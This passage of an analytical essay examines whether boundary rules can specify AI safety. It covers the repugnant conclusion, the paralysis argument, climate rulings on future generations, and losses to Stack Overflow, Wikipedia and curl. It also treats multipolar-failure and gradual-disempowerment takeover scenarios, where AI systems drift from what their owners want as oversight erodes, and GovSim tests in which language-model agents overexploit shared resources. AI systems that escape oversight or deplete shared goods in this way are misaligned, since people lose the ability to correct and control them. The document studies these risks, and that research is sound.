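The choice is much less clear when the numbers of people differ, as they probably would here, since cheap water attracts settlers. Suppose conservation leads to 10 million people with a well-being of 80 each, and depletion to 20 million at 50. The totals are 800 million and 1,000 million, so someone who maximises total well-being should drain the aquifer. By the same arithmetic, 900 million people with lives barely worth living, at 1 point each, would be better than the 10 million at 80. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy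 notes that at least some impersonal theories lead directly to it. Maximising the average avoids this result, but it implies that adding people with excellent lives makes things worse if everyone else's lives are slightly better still. In his last work on the problem, *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), Parfit tried to give weight to both the total benefit and how much each person receives.

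An AI that applied an impersonal principle itself would have to rank outcomes. But people could use the principle to decide how much water the list should protect, and the AI would then only have to keep to their figure.

### The paralysis argument

Small delays change who is born, which also causes trouble for people who believe in strong constraints against doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen start with an ordinary drive to the supermarket. The car slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A single trip may not be enough, but they estimate that anyone who affects the timing of about 700,000 days in other people's lives has probably changed who is born. Everything the new person does, including their effect on later births, then depends partly on the drive.

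Some of these people will hurt others. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so each new driver has roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal accident. Over the centuries, the trip may lead to many deaths. It probably prevents about as many, because the people who would have been born instead would also have driven.

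Someone who simply adds up good and bad effects can let these cancel. A believer in the constraint against doing harm cannot. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defines the constraint as the view that, other things being equal, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen add that most people who accept this also think harming someone is harder to justify than failing to benefit someone else. Suppose that causing a death counts k times as much as preventing one, and that the trip causes n deaths and prevents n. Its indirect effects then have a score of

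n − kn = −(k − 1)n.

If k is 2 and n is 1,000, the score is −1,000, which the benefits of a shopping trip cannot outweigh. If the driver stays at home, other deaths and rescues will follow, but she merely allows them, so the deaths get no extra weight and the rescues roughly cancel them out. Even saving a child's life doesn't avoid the problem, because the child and her descendants will greatly affect who lives and dies later. It seems to follow that people should do as little as possible.

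MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and that its absurdity counts against the usual constraints. They discuss several ways to resist it, most of which draw on earlier work by other philosophers.

James Lenman argued in 2000 that effects nobody could have foreseen are normally irrelevant to whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this requires a line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects, and that a fixed probability threshold is inadequate. Under such a threshold, if people may ignore a small enough chance of killing one person, they may also ignore the same chance of killing a million. Sobel had objected to exemptions for small risks on similar grounds.

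Warren Quinn and Fiona Woollard considered excluding harms that come about through somebody else's voluntary acts, which would remove most road deaths. A counterexample is an arms dealer who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing that he will use them to murder civilians. The exclusion could instead cover only harms that the agent has no particular reason to expect from the people involved. The example would not refute this narrower version, because the dealer knows what the dictator plans to do.

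Another reply, which draws on work by Johann Frick, is that nobody can reasonably object to the drive beforehand, because each person is as likely to gain from its distant effects as to lose, and the driver gets her groceries. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with a case adapted from Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance with an AI system that will run over a pedestrian when necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would be wrong, even though it might raise everyone's chance of survival. This intuition is less secure than the one about the arms dealer. Towns already let ambulances speed through red lights, although everyone knows that this will occasionally kill a pedestrian.

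The non-identity problem may also reduce the number of people the drive harms. If harming people means making them worse off, the drive can't harm anyone who owes their existence to it. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the new drivers will mostly injure people who would have existed anyway. They expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owes their existence to the drive.

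Staying still can also do harm. If an earthquake throws a man onto a woman's chest, he will suffocate her by not moving. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they are not certain the argument requires people to sit motionless, but they think whatever it requires instead would be almost as unappealing.

Their preferred response is for people to devote their lives to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction, so that the expected benefits are large enough to compete with the distant harms. The published version, *The paralysis argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021), keeps this response and describes it as highly demanding. The principle would be dangerous for an AI, because it would permit the AI to act only when trying to steer the whole future of civilisation, which is the kind of ambition that boundary rules are meant to rule out.

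### What the argument does to a safety specification

The paralysis argument applies directly to the example specification in the original Safeguarded AI thesis. That formula allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI's plan harms someone whom doing nothing would not have harmed. A delivery plan that leads to the birth of one different driver carries about a 1% chance of a fatal accident, which is a hundred times the limit. The plan may well prevent an equally serious accident somewhere else, but the formula doesn't subtract prevented harms.

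The formula also needs a rule for people who exist only because of the plan. If someone who never exists counts as unharmed, every injury these people ever suffer counts against the plan, including a broken finger at age 70. If the formula covers only people who exist either way, nothing that happens to group D counts.

Designers could tell the program to count only effects within a year. The distant traffic deaths would disappear from the calculation, but so would the dry aquifer. Designers could instead compare the expected value of C(w) with and without the plan. The deaths that the plan causes and prevents would then cancel, and injuries to group D would count without anybody having to identify the victims. But a rule that compares totals would let the AI kill one person to save two, which Nozick's side constraints forbid.

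It seems more promising to combine a strict rule against crossings the AI directly causes, whenever the victim lives, with long-lasting limits on conditions such as the water supply. This would cover the bomb, the solvent and the aquifer while still allowing deliveries. It is close to davidad's combination of boundaries and listed conditions. It wouldn't cover every indirect injury, but a rule that did would forbid almost everything the AI could do.

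### How courts have handled future people

Courts have mostly dealt with harm to people who do not yet exist by finding a victim who is already alive. The clearest example is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). The complainants, some of them children, challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. They thought this was too little, and the law left the targets after 2030 to be set later.

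The court held that unborn people and future generations do not yet have fundamental rights. The state can have a duty to protect them, but the court called this duty "objective", meaning that it gives nobody an individual right to enforce. The court also held that two environmental associations could not sue as advocates of nature. It did not find that Germany had failed in its duty to protect life and health.

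The complainants who lived in Germany won part of their case because the law threatened their own future freedom. Whatever people emit before 2030 leaves less of the country's carbon budget for later. Since almost everything people do causes some emissions, using up the budget early would mean severe restrictions afterwards. Nobody knows how to remove the carbon dioxide on a large scale, so the court held that the law already affected the complainants' rights. It gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out how the reduction targets would continue after 2030.

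This reasoning answers the absent-victim problem only for people who are already alive. It avoids the non-identity problem because a child who was ten in 2021 will be alive in 2035 under either a strict law or a lax one, and can be worse off under one of them. But it protects later generations only as far as their interests coincide with those of people alive today. The argument about freedom similarly didn't help the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, because they would never be subject to Germany's later restrictions.

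The objective duty extends further because the state does not owe it to any particular person. The court said that Germany must leave the natural foundations of life in a condition that does not force later generations into "radical abstinence". This requirement works like a threshold for whoever is alive then, so it applies despite the non-identity problem, although the court did not offer it as a solution.

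The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate for present and future generations, and what the legal consequences are for people of both when states cause significant harm. In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the court described present generations as "trustees of humanity" who should pass on dignified living conditions. It said states must give due regard to the interests of future generations when carrying out their existing obligations. But it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as an obligation in its own right. Whether individuals can bring claims depends on the treaties that apply to them.

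Lawrence (2026) writes in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* that the International Court of Justice avoided saying whether states owe anything to future generations. Only its vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, concluded in a separate opinion that they do. Lawrence worries that a government could meet the court's standard by announcing that it had considered future people and then carrying on as before. He also thinks the court could have let organisations submit arguments on behalf of future people, as guardians do for rivers and lagoons.

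The opinion therefore leaves the absent-victim problem largely open, and it doesn't address the non-identity problem. The idea of a trustee could help with both. A trustee can manage a fund for whichever grandchildren are born, without knowing who they will be. But she needs to know how much to leave them, and somebody again has to specify the threshold for "dignified living conditions".

Other international courts have gone further on future generations. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights decided a case that an association of older Swiss women had brought against Switzerland. Lawrence reports that the court relaxed its rules on who may sue, partly because future generations cannot take part in today's decisions. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted its own climate opinion on 29 May 2025, according to EarthRights International's *Inter-American Court Links Climate Emergency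 to Human Rights Obligations*. Lawrence writes that the court requires states to avoid placing disproportionate burdens on future generations and identifies an emerging trend towards recognising them as holders of rights. The opinion leaves unclear whether anyone could bring a claim for them. Neither decision depends on an answer to the non-identity problem.

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights is considering a similar request, which the Pan African Lawyers Union and dozens of other groups and lawyers submitted in May 2025. Lawrence, writing in September 2026, expected an opinion within months, but allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reported in November that it was due in 2027. The request lists future generations as a vulnerable group, so the judges can say whether those generations hold rights. If the court finds that they do, it may also have to explain what someone can complain about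 when the emissions that damaged her surroundings also helped bring her into existence.

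## Whether damage to institutions and information can be stated as a crossing

The volunteers in the review-queue case can complain today. They know who sent each report, but they would struggle to say what any sender did wrong. Much of the damage AI could do to institutions and sources of information is like this. Programmers ask a chatbot instead of a public forum, and a ministry replaces its clerks with software. These acts are lawful, and the people involved usually welcome them. But enough of them can empty the forum or give the government less reason to care what its citizens want.

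### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of an economy that kills everyone without any company intending it. Companies buy software that advises their managers and soon replaces them, and firms that refuse to automate fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade increasingly with one another until they need nothing from outside. Critch calls this network the production web. It sells people cheap goods and retires its workers on generous terms. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims have drifted away from human survival, they depend on the web too heavily to stop it, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

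Nobody in the story can win a lawsuit. The main test in American antitrust law is whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers are paying low prices. A boundary rule would do little better, since every customer agreed to buy and every manager accepted the retirement package. Davidad's list of conditions would forbid using up the oxygen, but it does not cover the years when people lose the ability to supervise the companies.

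Critch varies the details of the story. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. The ending is the same, because competition pushes every firm towards faster production whichever firm moves first. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person soon rejoins them. If regulators shut down one company in the web, a rival takes over its work. Someone who judged agents one at a time could find every company innocent while the process continued.

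A critic in the discussion of the post asked why this would happen if each company's AI really served its shareholders. Such an AI would warn the board that the oxygen was running out, and the shareholders also need to breathe. The critic added that keeping people alive costs too little to ruin a company that does it. Suppose one owner reinvests 95% of her income while everyone else reinvests 99%. If wealth grows in proportion to what people reinvest, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, she still has

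10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of her original share. (The critic's own rough figure was about half.)

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. A board that wants to keep up with its rivals tells its AI to check in less often, although it wishes all the boards would slow down together. The AI obeys, and its decisions drift a little further from what the board would have chosen. This is a good explanation of how owners might lose oversight, but a weaker one of why rich and frightened owners, with capable AI advisers, would fail to reach an agreement once the air was visibly getting worse.

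### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Two years later, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is accountable. Their decision tree begins with whether a single company, army or movement is mainly responsible for the technology. If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility, as in a tragedy of the commons. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. If somebody is responsible, the next branches depend on whether they expected a large effect on society, expected harm, and intended it. Pollution and misinformation that a company foresees and tolerates for profit count as "willful indifference". Critch and Russell divide deliberate harm into harm by criminals and harm by states.

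Critch and Russell designed the tree to cover every case, though they concede that this does not make it useful. An arbitrary division of harms could also cover every case. The production web reappears as one of their illustrations of diffuse responsibility, so the critic's question about shareholders applies here too. The tree also classifies harms by who made the technology rather than who used it. If one company's model wrote all 10,000 reports in the queue, the harm would probably count as an unexpectedly large effect of one product. If a thousand companies had each built their own model, it would count as diffuse responsibility, even though the volunteers would face the same number of reports.

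A more practical idea in *TASRA* is scope sensitivity. If a chatbot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person enjoys a walk, but if a million copies each do the same, the park becomes unbearable. Critch and Russell conclude that a system should behave differently, usually more cautiously, when many copies are running, so each copy needs at least a rough idea of how many others there are. They also want an institution to watch how algorithms interact worldwide, because there may be harmful patterns that no single company could notice.

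### Institutions that stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Nora Ammann of Safeguarded AI, extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people. They think this dependence matters more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

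In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruined the people who held it usually died out with them. But a belief that AI systems spread among themselves could outlast the people who held it.

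On this argument, each of these safeguards weakens if AI takes over the work, and repairing one can strain another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way, but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns capital, and the owners are human. Perhaps a few dozen people head the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems are honest, the systems will warn them that they are about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to coordinate. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe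 caused by misaligned AI. He also points out that a slow process leaves time to respond.

Defenders of the paper replied that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them, and that the people formally in charge of an institution often serve it more than they direct it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one contributor to the paper said that even perfectly loyal personal AI systems might not solve people's collective problems. For that contributor, the main question was whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together, and nobody has good evidence on that.

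In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that the paper he criticizes includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, and leaves out the strikes, political movements and backlash that have redirected earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism, and forums, software projects and funding agencies have already begun to push back. But while opposition changes the forecast, it doesn't turn any of the underlying acts into a crossing, since a company that replaces its accountants, for example, has only stopped buying their work.

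### Questions that nobody posts

Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, provides some of the best evidence of a shared source losing its contributors. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compares how posting there changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with how it changed on similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where the early chatbot was much less useful. This difference-in-differences design removes changes common to all the sites. For instance, if posts had fallen by 20% on Stack Overflow and by 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 16%, since 0.80/0.95 is roughly 0.84.

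Their first estimate was 16%, but the version published in 2024 put the fall in posts at 25% within six months, described as a lower bound partly because some people in Russia and China could reach ChatGPT anyway. Posts by experienced and inexperienced users fell by similar amounts, and readers rated the remaining posts about as highly as before. Comparing the sites supports a causal claim if they would otherwise have followed similar trends. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that the number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%, from 212,775 to 157,187. This before-and-after count is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall, because Stack Overflow had been shrinking for years before ChatGPT.

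The decline continued. The technology site DevClass reported fewer than 4,000 new questions in December 2025, down from around 200,000 a month at the peak in 2014. No study shows how much of that decline is due to AI rather than to strict moderation or competition from other sites.

*Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Burtch and colleagues found ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, perhaps because people go to Reddit for company as well as answers. Another study it describes found that the questions people still posted on one knowledge-sharing site had become more complex. The programmers who left may be better off, since a chatbot answers at once and doesn't reject duplicate questions. But the public loses the written record of their exchanges, which helped everyone who later searched for the same problem and gave AI companies data to train their models.

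*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) studied twelve language editions of Wikipedia and found no fall in readers or editors, though readership grew less where ChatGPT was available. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared individual articles and found that views and edits fell more for new, popular articles whose content ChatGPT could reproduce than for articles it could not. Comparing articles within one site gives better evidence of cause than the site's total traffic does. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It blamed AI summaries and social video, but it had also just improved its method for distinguishing people from bots, and the figure has no comparison group.

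The Foundation also complains about the bots that AI companies use to copy its pages. In April 2025 it reported that bots made about 35% of page views but accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that its local caches do not hold. A boundary rule can cover the bots, because Wikipedia can publish a limit on requests, and a bot that exceeds it is using the Foundation's computers without permission. No such rule covers the readers who stay away, although their absence may do more harm in the long run, since Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from its readers.

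### Reviewers under load

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers five days after its release. The answers looked plausible and took seconds to produce, but checking them required somebody who knew the subject. The volunteers could not keep up with the thousands that had arrived.

The same imbalance later affected curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its security team has about seven members, and the project had paid rewards for finding vulnerabilities since 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote that more than 15% of reports had once been real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, and he judged about a fifth of the reports to be "AI slop". The team had to read at least 20 reports for each real vulnerability, up from about seven. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. These are one maintainer's counts, with no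 comparison group, but the drop in the share of confirmed reports can be measured without guessing who used AI.

AI has also helped curl. In September 2025, researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find problems in the code, and his list led to about 50 fixes. By April 2026, Stenberg said he was getting less slop but so many good reports that they took up hours of his day. A rule against false reports would have solved his problem in 2025 but not this later one.

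Scientific conferences have the same problem with both submissions and reviews. Submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from about 11,600 for 2025 to about 19,500 for 2026, though the field was growing quickly anyway. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, classified 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for the 2026 conference, but only about 1% of the papers, as entirely AI-generated. These percentages depend on the detector, and they show how common the practice is rather than whether it does harm.

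*The AI Review Lottery* (Latona et al., 2024) matched similar papers at an earlier ICLR and estimated that a borderline paper's chance of acceptance was 4.9 percentage points higher if one of its reviewers had used AI. Matching cannot rule out hidden differences between the papers. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) provides firmer evidence, from a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025, that AI can improve reviews. An AI system sent randomly chosen reviewers suggestions about vague or unfair comments. About 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which version was which preferred the revised ones. The harm seems to come from using AI to avoid the work of reviewing, since AI that criticises a human's review can improve it.

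### Records that fill with machine-written text

Unreliable text also collects in the records that later readers and AI systems learn from. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. Each generation did worse, losing rare material first, and the last models produced nonsense.

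A simple case shows why. Draw n numbers from a bell curve, estimate its variance from them (dividing by n), draw n new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat. After k rounds the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)ᵏ

times the original. With 100 numbers in each round, only about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. Every sample tends to miss some of the extremes, and the next round cannot recover them.

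This result assumes that each generation throws away the old data, which hardly anyone does. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to it. In their linear model, if the first generation's error is e, replacement raises it to 10e after ten generations. With accumulation it is at most

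e(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) ≈ 1.55e,

and it never exceeds about 1.64e however long the process continues. Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse*, are less optimistic. They proved for a similar kind of model that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping.

Generated text can also be useful if chosen carefully. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on more than a thousand models, in which a mixture of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text could reach the same accuracy five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. Collapse is therefore unlikely for companies that keep clean archives and filter what they add, but it is a more serious worry for anyone who has to rely on whatever is on the public web.

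Part of this damage can be stated as a crossing. If an encyclopedia requires contributors to check and label machine-written text, anyone who pastes it in unlabelled breaks a condition of entry. In 2025 the English Wikipedia began allowing administrators to delete obviously unreviewed AI-generated articles without the usual week of discussion. But most of the web has no one to set or enforce such conditions, and a person who fills their own website with generated articles crosses no one's boundary.

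### Four rules for the review queue

In the review-queue case, a thousand agents each send 10 reports a day to volunteers who can read only 100 a day in total. To compare possible rules, suppose that 100 of the 10,000 reports describe real faults. Suppose also that the agents can pick out 200 promising reports, each with a 30% chance of being right, and that the other 9,800 each have a chance of about 0.4%. Volunteers who pick reports at random will find one real fault a day on average.

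Under an admission rule, the project accepts only reports that pass an automatic test, such as including a program that triggers the fault. If the test passes 90% of the real reports and 5% of the others, 585 get through. The volunteers read 100 of those and find about 15 real faults. To fit 90 real reports into a queue of 100, the test could let through only about one false report in a thousand. The senders will also learn what passes. And if the agents improve until thousands of their reports are real, the test will admit them all and the queue will overflow again, as Stenberg's did.

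*A fee.* Each sender leaves a deposit f and loses it if the report is false, while a real fault earns a reward b. A sender who believes that the report has a chance p of being right will gain on average if pb > (1 − p)f, or

p > f/(b + f).

With a $500 reward and a $25 deposit, the threshold is about 4.8%. The 9,800 poor reports are no longer worth sending, so 200 arrive, and the volunteers find 30 real faults among the 100 they read. But the fee also penalizes someone who stumbles on a fault and only wants to help. If she is 50% sure and there is no reward, reporting it costs her $12.50 on average. Conferences have begun to try milder fees. IJCAI, a large AI conference, introduced a $100 charge for 2026 that exempts papers whose authors have no other submission.

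A *rate limit* that divides the 100 places equally lets each agent send one report every ten days. If agents pick their reports at random, the volunteers still find one real fault a day, though the queue is much shorter. But in ten days an agent writes about 100 reports, of which two are promising. If each agent sends one of those, the volunteers find 30 real faults a day. The limit works by making agents sort their own reports. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health limited each researcher to six grant applications a year after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round, apparently with the help of AI. With software agents, the limit again has to apply to owners.

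*A rule about the project's health.* The rule could instead require the agents to keep the project working, for example by making sure that no report waits longer than a day. An agent cannot tell from its own conduct whether it is complying, because the delay also depends on the other 999 agents. Scope sensitivity suggests that if every agent knows 10,000 reports are competing for 100 places, each can send its own reports with a probability of 1%. About 100 will then arrive each day, and between 80 and 120 on most days. This keeps the queue healthy, but the volunteers still find only one real fault a day. The project could set its target in faults found, which is its real aim, but then no agent could know whether sending a particular report would break the rule.

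| Rule | Reports arriving each day | Real faults found each day | What counts as a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1 | nothing |
| Automatic test | 585 | 15 | sending a report that evades the test |
| $25 deposit | 200 | 30 | sending without the deposit |
| Rate limit, random choice | 100 | 1 | exceeding the limit |
| Rate limit, best report | 100 | 30 | exceeding the limit |
| Health rule with a 1% chance | about 100 | 1 | sending more often than the rule allows |

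These numbers depend on the assumptions, and a project could combine several of the rules. The admission rule, the fee and the rate limit all use the volunteers' existing power to set the terms on which they accept reports. Once they publish those terms, ignoring them resembles walking into a shop after closing time, and a checking program can detect violations without forecasting anything. The health rule can be checked only once somebody turns it into a limit on each sender.

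### Losses with no door to close

Setting terms of entry works where somebody controls who enters. Stack Overflow could ban machine-written answers, but it could not stop its users from leaving. A rule that counted leaving as a crossing would oblige programmers to keep asking strangers for help when they had a quicker way to get it. AI companies can owe something for what they take, and several now pay the Wikimedia Foundation for fast access to its articles. The money covers server costs but does not replace the readers who would have corrected a mistake and stayed on as editors.

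Damage to trust is harder still to state as a crossing. When the share of real reports to curl fell from 15% to 5%, an honest stranger's report became less believable, although she had done nothing differently. The people who sent the false reports never dealt with her. They changed what curl's volunteers could reasonably infer about someone like her. The volunteers make that inference in their own minds, from reports that arrived in the normal way, so by Critch's measure there is no infiltration. Rothbard would have found no invasion either, because he held that a reputation consists of other people's thoughts and so cannot belong to the person it concerns. A rule can forbid forgery because the forger deceives a particular reader, but honest, careless reports are harder to forbid, and a large number of them can do the same damage.

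Sometimes trust is lost without anyone being careless. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied about two million preprints. Researchers who appeared to have started using AI then produced substantially more papers, with some of the largest gains among scientists who probably do not speak English as a first language. That is a real benefit. But complex, polished writing, once a sign of a good paper, had become a sign of a weaker one among AI-assisted papers. Editors lost a rough guide to quality because many people had improved their prose.

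Institutions that stop needing people are in the same position as the forum that lost its users. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems. A legislature could limit either figure, or require a human official to sign certain orders. A program could check for the signature, and a ministry that issued an order without one would be crossing a legal line. The check would not show whether the official had read the order, or whether the government would have listened if she had refused to sign.

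## Whether the added rules stay cheap to check and leave agents free

Boundary rules appealed to AI researchers because they seemed simple to check and left people free to do anything that crossed no boundary. A program can instantly check an order for a signature, for example, without a forecast. The five answers to the soot, the atmosphere, the review queue and the depleted aquifer all add something to the rule. Some additions make checking harder, and others forbid conduct that hurts nobody.

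### The five answers against the four cases

This table uses Rothbard's definition of trespass, under which matter invades a person's property only if people can sense it or someone proves it does harm.

| Answer | Soot | Atmosphere | Review queue | Depletion | What a checker must know about one act | Harmless conduct it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons plus listed conditions | only above the listed limit | yes | no | yes, if the water entry lasts long enough | its effect on every listed condition, for as long as each entry lasts | safe projects whose effects nobody can forecast well |
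| Trespass | if people can sense it and trace it | no, until somebody proves an injury | no | no | where the matter came from and whether people can sense it | harmless smells and visible smoke |
| A boundary for the shared thing | if someone sets a limit for the local air | yes, if the limit covers oxygen | only with terms of entry | yes, if the limit covers pumping | the state of the resource and what its guardian allows | uses that exceed the limit but hurt nobody |
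| Individual allowances | yes, if the total is safe | yes, if the total is safe | the number of reports, but not their quality | yes, if the total is safe | the agent's own use and its allowance | exceeding a share while others leave theirs unused |
| Judging the effect directly | weighs it, and may let some continue | yes, if it looks decades ahead | not if each agent judges alone | yes, if it counts people born later | the future with and without the act, including what others do | welcome changes that the measure counts as impact |

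The list of protected conditions needs one of the hardest checks in the table, even though an entry can be as simple as a single threshold. To check a plan against "oxygen above 19%", a program has to forecast the atmosphere for as long as the entry lasts.

Trespass concerns one act and one victim, but someone still has to trace the soot on a windowsill to a particular chimney. If every particle counted as a trespass, nobody would need to ask whether people can sense it, but the rule would forbid breathing. Even this rule would not cover machines that only use up oxygen, because they put nothing into anyone's lungs.

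Each agent alone adds almost nothing to the harm done to the review queue, so judging effects directly misses that harm unless somebody first decides how busy the queue should be.

Allowances are the cheapest to check, since an inspector needs only the agent's meter reading and its limit. Somebody still has to forecast how much use the resource can sustain, but only once a year instead of before each act. Suppose surveying an aquifer costs $1 million a year, metering each withdrawal costs 1 cent, and forecasting the effects of each withdrawal costs $5. A thousand agents that each pump ten times a day make 3.65 million withdrawals a year. The survey and metering together cost about $1.04 million, against $18.25 million for individual forecasts. At these prices, allowances are cheaper above about 200,000 withdrawals a year. For a single dominant AI that makes a few enormous decisions, forecasting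 each one may cost less.

Allowances restrict freedom somewhat, although trading lets a boat that stays in port sell its share to one that wants to catch more. The loss of freedom also grows as designers add limits. The Oxford programme on Silicon Boundaries counts 45 possible limits. If each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless plans, independently of the others, about 36% would fail at least one. The true share would probably be lower, because the same plans would tend to fail several limits at once, but many mild limits can still be very restrictive together.

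### Whom the rule stops when many acts combine

Even a rule that covers a harm must specify whom to stop. Suppose a river can absorb 100 units of waste a day. Three factories release 50, 40 and 30 units, so the total is 120 and the fish die. If any one factory released nothing, the total would be at most 90 and the fish would live. Each factory is therefore a cause in the usual legal sense that the fish would have lived but for its waste.

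Now suppose four factories release 40 units each. The river receives 160 units, and it would still receive 120 if any one factory released nothing. By the same test, none of the four caused the deaths, although together they polluted more than the three did.

Legal philosophers have a weaker test for such cases, under which an act counts as a cause if it belongs to some set of acts that was enough to produce the harm and would not have been enough without it. Any three of the four factories are enough and any two are not, so all four count. The test is a sensible way to assign blame afterwards. It is less useful beforehand, because the river can safely take the waste of two factories and the test gives no way to choose which two.

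A rule could let the first two factories to arrive operate and stop the others. It could also limit each of the four to 25 units, or let them trade so that whoever can cut back most cheaply does so. All of these save the fish, so the choice depends on fairness and cost. Going by order of arrival rewards speed, which among software agents could favor whoever has the fastest computers.

People can also dispute how to divide the blame. In the case of three factories, the fish would not have died without waste from all three, which is a reason to blame them equally. Dividing the blame by volume of waste would instead assign 42% to the largest factory and 25% to the smallest.

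Harm can also pass through several systems in turn instead of adding up. Suppose one AI system misreads a sensor, a second uses the reading to order extra pumping, and a third opens the valves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a record called decision–action lineage, which follows information from its source through each inference and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. An investigator could use such a record to find the misread sensor.

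Darapaneni and colleagues also want controls to apply at the moment of action, which in this example is when the valves open. A limit applied then would stop the excess pumping, whichever system had made the mistake.

The record is less helpful for the river. Even if all four factories kept perfect logs, each log would show an ordinary release of 40 units. To see anything wrong, an investigator would have to add up the releases and know how much the river can absorb.

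### Whether AI agents hold back without an enforced limit

Designers would need fewer limits if AI agents shared resources sensibly on their own. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, using a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so from a full lake the five can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run succeeds if the fish last 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

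Most of the fifteen models never succeeded, and several used up the resource in the first month. Each model had only 15 runs. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 (53.3%), followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 (46.7%) and GPT-4 Turbo with 6 (40%). Communication reduced overuse by 21%. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit to groups of four GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell to 33.3%. In one run that went well, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

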